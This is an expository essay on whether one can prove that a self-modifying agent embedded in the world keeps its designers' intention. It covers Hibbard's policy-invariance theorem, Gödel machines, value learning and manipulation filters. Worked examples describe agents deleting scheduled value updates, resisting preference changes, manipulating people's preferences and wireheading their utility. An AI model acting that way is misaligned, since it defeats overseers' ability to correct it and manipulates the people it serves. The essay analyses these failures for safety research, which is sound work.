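# Proving that an agent embedded in the real world keeps its design intention

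## Agents inside the world they act on

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it observes and acts on. Most mathematical theories of agents place the agent outside its environment, much as a player sits outside a video game. Real machines run on hardware in the same physical world they act on, so that world can alter them, and they can alter themselves. An open problem in AI safety is whether anyone can prove that such a machine will keep to its design intention, meaning what its designers meant it to do, including how they meant it to change. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved that an idealised agent outside its world never chooses to change the rule by which it picks actions, but he saw little prospect of a comparable proof for an agent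 inside the world.

### A machine that runs a warehouse

A machine that manages a warehouse might read stock levels, incoming orders and the positions of its robots, then send pallets to shelves and buy goods from suppliers. It might also be able to rent more computing power or install a new version of its own planning program. The usual formalism treats these as actions like any other.

Hibbard divides time into steps. At step t the agent sends an action a_t and receives an observation o_t, each from a finite set. The history h is the record so far, (a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t). For the warehouse machine, this is a log of every instruction it has issued and every reading it has received. A policy π assigns an action to each possible history.

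The agent ranks histories with a utility function u, which assigns each one a number between 0 and 1, higher for preferred histories. For the warehouse, let u be the share of the day's orders that leave on time. The function can be as complicated as anyone likes, and it can express any preferences among histories that are complete (the agent can rank any two, or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). An agent whose preferences run in a circle may have no best action. In the MIRI interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard concluded that an analysis of utility-maximising agents therefore covers every agent that can decide among outcomes.

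Two more ingredients bring in the future. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later utilities, so that a utility n steps ahead counts only γⁿ times its face value. The environment model ρ is the agent's learned, approximate description of how its environment responds: ρ(o | ha) is the probability it gives to observation o if the agent takes action a after history h. The value v of an action, and of a history, then follows from two equations that feed each other:

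v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all observations o

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha), with the maximum taken over all actions a

The first averages over what the environment might do next, and the second assumes the agent then makes its best reply. Together they expand into a tree of possible futures, as in chess. The optimal policy picks the action with the highest v(ha).

Suppose the machine must choose, once and for all, between keeping its old planner and installing a new one. The old planner ships 80 per cent of orders on time every day. Installing the new one shuts the warehouse for a day. After that, the new planner ships 95 per cent on time with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it turns out faulty and ships only 50 per cent on time. At γ = 0.9, keeping the old planner is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 8. Upgrading is worth nothing on the first day and 0.9 ×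 (0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 5) = 8.145 from then on, so the machine upgrades. At γ = 0.8, keeping the old planner is worth 4 and upgrading is worth 3.62, so the machine keeps the old planner. The figures for the new planner all come from the environment model. If the planner has a defect that the model does not foresee, the machine will value the planner as though the defect did not exist.

A model starts from a prior, which is the set of probabilities given to possible environments before any observation. The best-known prior is the one used by AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible environment and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Observations then rule out the programs that fail to reproduce the history. No computer can carry out the full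 calculation. A designer can also choose a different prior, and two warehouse machines with identical logs but different priors may make different predictions about how a new supplier will behave. Whatever an agent infers about its environment depends on such assumptions, which Hibbard calls arbitrary.

### Outside the world and inside it

AIXI is the standard example of a Cartesian agent, one that stands outside its environment and touches it only through observations and actions. Its actions respond to what it observes, but, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, picture such an agent as Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller. Alexei can hold the entire game in his head,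 along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because no event in the game can reach his brain. (They call agents like him "dualistic"; other writers say "decoupled".)

Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent. She is a physical part of the world she is trying to improve, runs on limited resources, and can be altered by her environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of her situation. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. They add that the four are entangled, as the warehouse machine shows. Its computer stands in a server room in the building it manages. A leaking roof or a technician with a password can change the program without passing through any sensor, and an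 instruction to save electricity on cooling may slow the machine's own processors.

A complete model of the environment would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem a formal setting in which the environment is a computation and the agent is a bounded region of it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells on an infinite grid, so however much its designers enlarged the patch, the environment would still have more capacity. An embedded agent therefore has to approximate, both in its model and in its search through possible futures. More computing power improves the approximation, which is why Hibbard expects an agent that takes its own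 limits into account to seek more resources, and to change in doing so.

The equations also treat the history as given, but an embedded agent keeps its history in physical memory. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied environments that can edit that memory. According to Hibbard, their agent could look for entries that contradict its own logic, such as a logged instruction that its policy would never have issued, but in general it could not be certain whether the environment had tampered with its memory. They also constructed an environment in which every deterministic reward-seeking agent receives nothing forever, while an agent that picks at random among k actions can expect 1/k. Hibbard thinks the realistic case is less severe, because a designer may be able to give the agent a small store that the environment can neither read nor change, and keep codes there that authenticate the rest of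 the memory.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives up the boundary between agent and environment entirely. In the most radical version of its framework, the environment computes the agent and may compute a different one at each step, so a sequence of agents replaces the sequence of actions and observations. This covers any way a machine might change or break, but it gives very little basis for calculation. Hibbard objects that the framework offers no way to work out the probabilities it depends on, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes too few assumptions.

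Other agents can also exploit a machine whose actions they can predict. If a supplier's software learns the warehouse machine's reordering rule, it can raise prices the day before each order. Hibbard studied a simple version of this problem in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with enough computing power to model a deterministic opponent wins every round. Hibbard also ran simulations in which each player predicted the other from a lookup table that grew with wins and shrank with losses. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the table space and the other never recovered. A player can protect itself by choosing at random, since it then wins half the games whatever the opponent knows.

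An agent may have to predict parts of the world that are also predicting it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the agent predict its own actions together with its observations, as parts of a single universe. The most general agents in the paper rely on reflective oracles, an idealised device for answering questions about machines that have access to the same device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles as a route to embeddedness, but they name one serious limitation. An agent of this type has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement, including a decision like the warehouse machine's about its planner.

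### What a proof establishes, and who gives it

A mathematical proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises hold. Suppose a warehouse robot never exceeds 2 metres per second, starts to brake within half a second of detecting an obstacle, needs 1 metre to stop, and detects every stationary obstacle at 3 metres. Then it travels at most 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it never hits a stationary obstacle. If somebody spills oil on the floor and the braking distance becomes 4 metres, the robot hits the shelf. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is no longer true. Hibbard's theorem is also conditional, and one of its premises is that the environment can interact with the agent only through observations and actions.

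It also matters who does the proving. Designers who prove something about an agent before they switch it on can use any mathematics they like and take years, but their proof has to cover every later version of the agent, including versions they have never seen. The agent can instead prove something about an upgrade before installing it. It can then examine the actual program, but it has to find the proof with its own limited resources, and people have to trust its reasoning.

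Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Hibbard describes, combines a proof by the agent with a proof by its designer. The machine replaces its program only after proving that the new program will earn more expected utility than the old one. Schmidhuber, the designer, proved that whenever the machine switches under this rule, it could not have done better by continuing to search. A model by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff relies more on the agent's own proofs. Its agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal, and building a successor, a new agent to take over its task, counts as an action.

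### Where the question came from

The demand for such proofs became explicit around 2013, when Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, called on researchers to build systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". They had little faith in rules imposed from outside, which a more intelligent system could probably get around, so they wanted the system's goals to be safe and stable from the start. They also worried that a safe machine might design an unsafe successor, and argued that a safety mechanism should still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it and any upgrade were safe.

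Yampolskiy and Fox conceded that existing methods could not formally prove that an agent preserves its goals. A single bug would void such a guarantee, and a hardware fault could introduce a bug long after the design was finished. Some researchers had already argued that the problem was insoluble, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. But Yampolskiy and Fox saw the agent itself as a powerful ally, since a system working towards a goal has a reason to protect that goal from change.

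Others were also arguing for proof at the time. Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), a page by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, recommends mathematical proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing safety and notes its successful use in safety-critical applications. Omohundro made the case again, with the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cautioned in the institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that proofs raise confidence but never make it complete.

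In the 2015 interview, Hibbard granted that systems built on logical deduction offered a better chance of proving safety than systems built on statistical learning, but he knew of no compelling demonstration that deductive systems worked. He proposed that designers give up on certainty, estimate the probability that an agent violates its design intention, and look for ways to minimize it. For instance, they might keep the agent from acting in the world until the estimated errors in its environment model and utility function were small enough.

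## What a design intention is and what counts as keeping it

Let M_t be the whole agent at step t: its program, its memory, what it has learned, and the hardware that runs it. The design intention is a condition D that M_t either satisfies or fails, given the state of the world at that step. The agent keeps its design intention, or has design invariance, if it satisfies D at every step, whatever changes it has gone through. A violation is an event after which an agent that satisfied D no longer does.

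Because D can refer to the world, an agent can violate D by staying the same while the world changes. "Rank outcomes as the residents of this town rank them now" is a single condition, but the ranking that satisfies it may be different in ten years. A bad result, however, is not necessarily a violation. If snow closes the roads and every order leaves the warehouse late, the machine may still be doing exactly what its designers meant.

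### What may change and what may not

Design invariance is not equivalent to any of the things that are easier to check, such as an unchanged policy, utility function or program.

A policy already covers every possible history, so an agent can respond to new observations without changing it. But suppose the designers meant the warehouse machine to plan further ahead whenever it gets more processors. If technicians install new processors and the machine keeps the same policy, it violates its design intention. If it starts to plan ten days ahead instead of three, it keeps the intention but changes its policy, because it will buy different stock after the same history. Hibbard's theorem is about an unchanged policy, so it protects the design intention only where the designers want a fixed policy.

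The machine's utility function was the share of orders that leave on time. If the designers meant it to serve the town's wishes, and the residents come to care about noise from lorries at night, the old function no longer matches the designers' intention. Adding a term for noise keeps that intention, even though it changes the function.

A program can go wrong through what it learns even if its code never changes. If somebody feeds the machine forged surveys, the same code will serve wishes that nobody has. But no designer would object if the machine replaced its sorting routine with a faster one that produced identical output.

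### Hibbard's three intentions

Hibbard sets three intentions for his own agent. It should recognise that it can only approximate its equations, and be able to judge the value of additional resources to it. It should be able to choose at random when that helps, so that other agents cannot predict it. It should also follow human values, through a utility function that becomes more accurate as the environment model improves and that changes as people change, but it should not alter people to make them easier to please.

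Most of the difficulty comes from the intention about human values. Hibbard acknowledges that an evolving utility function is risky, but he thinks one that differs greatly from humanity's values is riskier. For example, few people today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

He also doubts that people can write down their values accurately. His agent therefore learns a model of the world, including its people, and has each modelled person explore a simulated future and score it between 0 and 1. It combines the scores in an average that favours raising the lowest ones. The resulting utility function, u(h_m, h_x, h′), takes three histories. The agent learns its model from h_m and has the modelled people from the end of h_x score h′, so people from one year can judge the world of another.

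### Frozen judges and moving judges

In an earlier version of the design, in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the judges are people as they are when the agent begins to act. Altering people afterwards cannot raise the score, because the altered people are not the judges. The list of judges is also fixed, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. In the later book, Hibbard also assigns a score of zero for any judge the model predicts to be dead. Excluding dead judges from the average could have rewarded the agent for the deaths of dissatisfied people.

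But Hibbard wants the agent to replace its judges as time passes, and the replacement conflicts with the utility function. Suppose the residents care only about fast delivery today, and from tomorrow they will also want quiet nights. By today's values, running lorries through the night scores 0.9 a day and stopping them scores 0.5. The agent's definition includes an update to the new values tomorrow, after which it would stop the lorries. If it keeps the update, it expects 0.9 today and 0.5 on every later day, a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 at γ = 0.9. If it deletes the update, it expects 0.9 every day, a discounted total of 9, so it deletes the update.

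Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. In the MIRI interview he describes it as a general hazard of adding "special" actions, which do not maximise utility, to an agent that otherwise maximises it. An agent that has to respect a constraint has the same kind of motive to remove it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) likewise holds that a rational agent resists changes to its preferences by default.

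Letting the judges change freely creates a different incentive. If each day's residents score that day, the machine can score well by making them like the sound of lorries.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found the same problem in a general model of people whose preferences an AI system can influence. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want to see nothing else. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time after that, so it converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that goes by Bob's initial preferences does not convert him, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one.

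Using people's initial preferences does not guarantee that the system leaves people as they are. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition turns him into an unhappy poet. Judging outcomes by initial preferences removes the reward for making people easy to please, but the agent may still change people while pursuing an outcome that those preferences favor.

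### Comparing people before and after an action

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, lets the judges move but filters out actions that win approval by changing them. The agent looks back over its own record. For an action at step i, it adds up the utilities from then until the present step t:

pv(i, l, k) = [Σ γ^(j−i) · u(h_l, h_k, h_j)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), summed over j from i to t

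The division puts short and long records on the same scale. The agent works this out with judges from just before the action (k = i − 1), and again with judges from a later step n, using the model from step i − 1 both times. Then it takes the difference:

δ(n) = pv(i, i−1, n) − pv(i, i−1, i−1)

The events, the weights and the model are identical in both terms, so a positive δ(n) means that people at step n like the same events better than people did before the action. Hibbard offers three conditions, and the designer has to choose one:

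- Condition 1: δ(n) ≤ 0 for every n from i to t.
- Condition 2: the sum of all the δ(n) is at most 0.
- Condition 3: the sum of all the (n − i + 1) · δ(n) is at most 0, so later judges weigh more.

An action that meets the chosen condition keeps the value that people gave it beforehand, pv(i, i−1, i−1). An action that fails gets zero. The agent learns from these records how valuable its possible next actions are likely to be. (Hibbard describes condition 3 as a limit on the slope of a regression line. His formula gives that slope only for a line forced through zero at the step before the action.)

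Take γ = 0.5 and a record of three days. If a group of judges gives all three days the same score s, then pv = 2s. Suppose people before the action would score each day at 0.4. The action is then worth 0.8 unless the filter rejects it.

| Action | Score per day from judges on days 1, 2, 3 | δ on days 1, 2, 3 | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising that makes people love night lorries | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | fails | fails (1.8) | fails (4.0) |
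| Free gifts that buy a day's goodwill | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | fails | passes (−0.2) | passes (−0.8) |
| Persuasion that annoys at first and works later | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0, 0.2 | fails | passes (−0.2) | fails (0.2) |

Condition 1 rejects an action if people like its results better on even a single day. Condition 2 allows the slow persuasion for now, but would reject it on the fifth day if the last score held. The conditions protect people from a new kind of manipulation only if the agent generalises correctly from past actions to future ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability.

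### Would the filter allow a school?

Suppose the action is instead a literacy scheme that comes with a library. People who cannot read score the days with a library at 0.4, and as they learn, they score the same days at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. These scores are the same as for the advertising campaign, so the scheme fails every condition and gets zero.

This is awkward for Hibbard, who names education and the reduction of poverty as major causes of change in human values, and who expects an AI system that follows those values to provide better education. The filter would allow some of that education. It penalises changes that make people easier to please, whatever their cause, but not changes in the opposite direction. A course that makes people more critical of their town passes with its full value because δ is negative, and so does an action that makes people bitter.

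It can also attribute to an action changes that the action did not cause. Hibbard treats δ as the increase in value that the action causes by modifying people, but the formula compares people before and after the action, not with and without it. If the residents come to like night deliveries because a heatwave has made the days unbearable, whatever the machine did just before the change may get zero, even if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues instead define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop if the system did nothing.

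That comparison does not settle which influences are acceptable. Deliberately shaping preferences is not wrong in itself, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists fields in which people accept it, from moral education to public health work on smoking. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical model can fit one story in which the influence looks sinister and another in which it looks welcome, so the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective. The advertising campaign and the literacy scheme are two such stories. More information about how the change came about might distinguish them, such as whether the person reflected on it, which δ does not record. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not count a user's values as distorted if the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result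 represents their own values.

One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare would do better here. It allows a system to influence people only if the result is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have. Suppose readers and non-readers would both score the town without the scheme at 0.3. Both groups rate the scheme higher, so it passes. If the present residents would score quiet nights at 0.7 and the campaign at 0.4, the campaign fails. The objective's weakness is that it is too cautious. When the possible selves disagree enough, as in Bob's case, it allows the system only to do nothing.

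### Agents that learn what to value

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed another way to accommodate changing values. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on the history so far. It scores a history h by the probability-weighted average Σ P(u | h) · u(h). The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a sandwich-delivery drone to explain that the agent has to evaluate an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. Learning is then part of what the agent maximises, and the agent has no separate update to delete.

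Hibbard replies that the weighted average is itself a single, unchanging utility function. He sees no advantage in calling it an evolving one unless the designer specifies how the history determines the probabilities. This seems right, and it also shows that we learn little about design invariance from knowing that a utility function hasn't changed. A fixed function like this can track the residents' wishes for centuries or track forged surveys, depending on what counts as evidence.

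An agent that learns its values may also prefer to learn some values over others. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that manipulate how they learn their values, a problem he called "motivated value selection". In his example, an agent assigns equal probability to the views that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which view is right.

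Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, it will end up with one cake (worth 0.5 to it now) or three deaths (worth 1.5) with equal probability, so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and gets 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The warehouse machine has the same motive for deleting its update. If the agent instead judges each future by the values it would hold there, asking is worth the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, so it asks. But if it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question.

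Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's actions may not change the probability it expects to assign later to any utility function, so an agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right. The rule must also hold conditional on every fact. Otherwise the agent might avoid a message such as "the right option is the harder one", which favours neither cake nor death but lowers what the agent expects to achieve. Armstrong does not know how to design an agent that obeys the rule.

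He does have an explicit design for a more modest aim, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches from a utility function u to another, v, the update subtracts what it expects to get from v and adds what it would have expected from u had the switch failed. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking or hastening the switch. However, it may have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

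Hibbard regards motivated value selection as one case of a broader inconsistency between what an agent maximises and how it changes. His own agent learns to predict the values that its whole procedure assigns, including the replacement of judges, so he thinks it avoids this inconsistency. That removes one motive for violating the design intention, but it does not repair the filter, because the filter is part of the procedure the agent learns.

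### The program as the invariant

Hibbard's equations express the design intention, and a program approximates the equations. Because nobody can test what the designers meant, he proposes to treat the program as the invariant, as long as it leaves room for the agent to evolve. None of the agent's actions edit the program directly, but the agent can still act on the world, enlarge its sets of actions and observations, and run parts of the program on new hardware after checking that the hardware is reliable. The program should even allow more efficient code, once the agent has verified it. Its exact text may therefore change, but its structure and function must stay the same. Hibbard concedes that no simple filter would catch indirect changes, such as building another agent that performs "brain surgery" on the first, and he relies on removing the motive for them.

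A program is much easier to inspect than an intention, but it captures the intention only as accurately as the two translations that produced it, from meaning into equations and from equations into code. An agent that preserves its program perfectly also preserves any error in either translation. If the equations penalise schools, for example, the agent will go on penalising schools. Hibbard says that a proposal as complex as his is likely to contain errors.

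The program also doesn't include what the agent learns. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. An agent with correct code could still make this mistake. Hibbard accepts that an agent can satisfy its design intention only as accurately as its environment model allows.

The list of judges can change gradually while the program stays the same. Hibbard suggests that the existing judges decide by consensus who counts as human, so that the values of new kinds of beings can be represented. If each generation of judges admits members slightly unlike itself, the same program may end up serving a population that its designers would not have recognised. Whether this violates the design intention depends on what the designers meant by "human", which can't be determined from the program.

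## A proof that an agent outside its world never chooses to change its policy

According to Proposition 8.1 in Hibbard's book, a Cartesian agent that may replace its own policy at every step, and has all the computing power it needs to decide whether to do so, will never replace it. Hibbard had already proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He wanted to know whether an agent with no motive to falsify its own observations might rewrite its utility function and then start to falsify them.

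### Policies that choose their successors

To allow for self-modification, Hibbard has each policy return two things. After history h, π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩, where a′ is the action to take now and π′ is the policy to use afterwards. Let A be the set of actions and Π the set of policies the agent can choose from. The value of a policy follows from two equations, much like those for the warehouse machine:

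v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where ⟨a′, π′⟩ = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao), summed over all observations o

The first equation follows a policy through its own replacement. Once π hands over to π′, the rest of the value depends on what π′ does. But the utility function u stays the same throughout, whichever policy is in charge. The optimal agent π* chooses an action and a next policy together:

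π*(h) = the pair ⟨a, π⟩ with the highest v(π, ha), over all a in A and π in Π

If several pairs tie for the highest value and any of them contains π*, the agent keeps π*, so it switches only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks this is reasonable, since an agent has no reason to spend effort changing itself for no gain.

The definition of π* is circular, because π* belongs to the set it chooses from and its value depends on its own future choices. The last equation therefore states a condition that π* must meet, but doesn't show that any policy meets it. Hibbard requires only that Π contain π*, and suggests that Π could be a set of programs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that he assumes an optimal policy exists, and they supply the missing argument.

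In their version, the history also records which policy the agent chose at each step, and this means that Π cannot contain every possible policy. A policy has to pick a next policy after each history. With three policies and two histories there are already 3 × 3 = 9 ways to do that, so there must be at least nine policies. Adding the new ones creates still more ways to choose, and the set never catches up with itself, even if it is infinite. (Hibbard's histories leave out the choice of policy, which avoids this contradiction, but the usual axioms of set theory still rule out a function that has itself among its outputs.)

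Everitt and colleagues solve this by having each policy return a name, such as the text of a program, which an interpreter turns into a policy. Some policies will have no name, and the best one might be among them. So they start from an ordinary optimal policy, one that only picks actions, which is known to exist when utilities are discounted. They then add a new name, p*, for the policy that takes the same actions and always returns p*. For an agent with unlimited computing power, no chain of replacements can do better than p*, because any such chain behaves like some ordinary policy and has the same value as that policy.

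### The proof

Suppose the proposition is false. Then after some history h, π* takes an action a′ and hands over to a different policy π′. Because of the rule about ties, it would have kept itself if any action followed by π* had been just as good. So

v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha) for every action a.

This includes the case a = a′, which gives v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha′). The action is now the same on both sides, and only the policy that takes over differs. The second equation turns each side into an average over the next observation:

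Σ ρ(o | ha′) · v(π′, ha′o) > Σ ρ(o | ha′) · v(π*, ha′o)

The weights on the two sides are equal, so the left side can be larger only if at least one of its values is larger. There must be an observation o for which v(π′, ha′o) > v(π*, ha′o). Write h′ for the history ha′o. After h′, let π′ choose the pair ⟨a″, π″⟩ and let π* choose the pair ⟨b, σ⟩. By the first equation,

u(h′) + γ · v(π″, h′a″) > u(h′) + γ · v(σ, h′b).

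Subtracting u(h′) from both sides and dividing by γ leaves v(π″, h′a″) > v(σ, h′b). But π* chose ⟨b, σ⟩ after h′ because no pair of an action in A and a policy in Π has a higher value, and ⟨a″, π″⟩ is one of those pairs. This is a contradiction, so π* never switches to another policy. A successor would be worth installing only if it sometimes chose better than π*, which is impossible because π* already makes the best choice after every history.

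The last step of the proof works only because both sides contain the same u and the same γ. Hibbard's earlier version explicitly requires a constant discount. Suppose an agent instead gives weight 1 to the present step, 0.5 to the next and 0.45 to the one after that. At step 2 it can take a utility of 0.5 or wait until step 3 for 0.8. Waiting is better by the agent's weights at step 1 (0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), but at step 2 taking the 0.5 is better (0.5 against 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). The agent therefore gains at step 1 by installing a policy that will wait.

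### Paperclips and staples

A machine gains 1 per step from making paperclips. With γ = 0.9, it values its future at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It could install a successor that makes only staples and that gains 2 per step from them by its own utility function. The machine's present utility function gives nothing for staples, so by that function the successor is worth 0 and the machine refuses the change. If it judged the successor by the successor's own utility function, it would count 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and switch. (Hibbard's utilities cannot exceed 1, but halving all the numbers brings them into range without altering either choice.)

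Hibbard's agent refuses to change its policy because his equations keep u fixed. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens if a designer writes the equations differently. They distinguish three kinds of agent by the utility function each uses to score the future and the policy each expects to follow in it. In the table, u and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ are its successor's. Each agent averages the expression in the second column over the possible next observations.

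| Agent | What it averages | Keep making paperclips | Install the staple-maker | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | u(hao) + γ · v(π′, hao) | 10 | 0 | keeps |
| Ignorant | u(hao) + γ · v(π, hao) | 10 | 10 | indifferent |
| Hedonistic | u′(hao) + γ · v(π, hao), with later steps scored by later utility functions | 10 | 20 | switches |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the hedonistic agent's best option is to install a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, since this gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move. The command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, so the agent no longer has any reason to play well. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, and might be hard to stop.

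The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions even if it installs a different one. Everitt and colleagues proved that it assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor policy they install at one step. It has no motive to harm itself, but it could wreck its own circuits by accident and would not count this as a loss. Designers who picture their agent as outside the world will typically build this kind of agent.

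Everitt and colleagues proved that if the first policy of Hibbard's realistic agent is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the first utility function. Their proof goes one step at a time. If the current policy acts optimally but installs a successor that would act badly after some observation, the successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal policy would therefore not have installed it.

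This result does not depend on Hibbard's rule about ties. A realistic agent may replace its program with a faster one that behaves identically, or break a tie at random, without losing any utility as measured by its original utility function. Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues fairly object that this is also true of ignorant agents. Only the rule about ties would make an ignorant agent keep its policy, so a designer who left the rule out would get no protection.

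The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent can reach by following its policies, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations that its own actions rule out. The guarantee also depends on the agent assigning every observation a nonzero probability. If the warehouse machine were certain that a fire alarm would never sound, adopting a successor that locked the doors during a fire would not lower its expected utility.

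In 2011, before Hibbard published his proof, Orseau and Ring studied agents that rewrite their own code. In their model, an infinitely fast external device runs the agent's code, and the environment can read the code but cannot alter it. Their agent chooses its next program by the program's expected value, much as Hibbard's does, although they give no rule for ties. According to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, one result was that an agent could change its code so that it could no longer optimise its utility function. They called such agents "mortal".

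Hibbard's earlier version has to exclude even read access for his proof to work. If a customer can read the paperclip machine's code and pays only machines that run a certain program, the chance of being paid depends on which policy the machine installs. The two averages in the proof would then have different weights, so a larger total would no longer imply a larger value after some observation. Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that the probability of an observation does not depend on any changes the agent has made to itself.

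### The Gödel machine

Hibbard's agent never changes its policy because it starts with the optimal one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine with limited time and memory whose initial program is usually far from optimal. One part of the program acts in the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, the utility function, and whatever the designer knows about the environment.

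The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

U(switch at time t₁) > U(do not switch at time t₁)

U is the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. The machine can either switch, which means running the rewrite, or continue its present program, including the search for proofs. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finds a proof and can still act by t₁, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software. This includes the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the new one is better according to the old one.

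The machine does not need to calculate either side of the inequality if it can prove which is larger. For instance, it may be able to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change, without calculating how much reward the extra speed will bring.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that such a switch has a higher expected utility than further searching. The proof is that not switching already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so if waiting were better, the target theorem would be false. The same reasoning covers the rewrites that follow, because if a rewrite were likely to lead to harmful ones, its expected utility would already include that harm.

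Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, meaning that the new program is better than continuing the search, not that it is the best program possible. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove from its axioms with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber also offers a version that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine makes a change as soon as it has proved that the change will do no harm. A similar theorem holds for that version.

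The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a false axiom may be consistent with the others and still lead the machine to a disastrous rewrite. One example is an axiom stating that a memory chip never fails.

This matters most for the hardware, which the theorem treats as fixed. The machine's internal state s changes from one cycle to the next by a hardwired rule, s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)), where Env is the state of the environment. Inputs arrive in one reserved place, and only when the program asks for them. A rewrite may change the software but not the parts of the state reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. Schmidhuber does imagine a machine that spends ten of its hundred years building faster computers, but its proof that this is worthwhile still relies on the original hardware working as described. He grants that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that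 a realistic machine would prove only that its statements hold with some probability. (His earlier self-changing programs had tested their changes instead of proving them.)

The Gödel machine does not need the unlimited computing power that Hibbard assumes, but its design still assumes a barrier between the machine and its world. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

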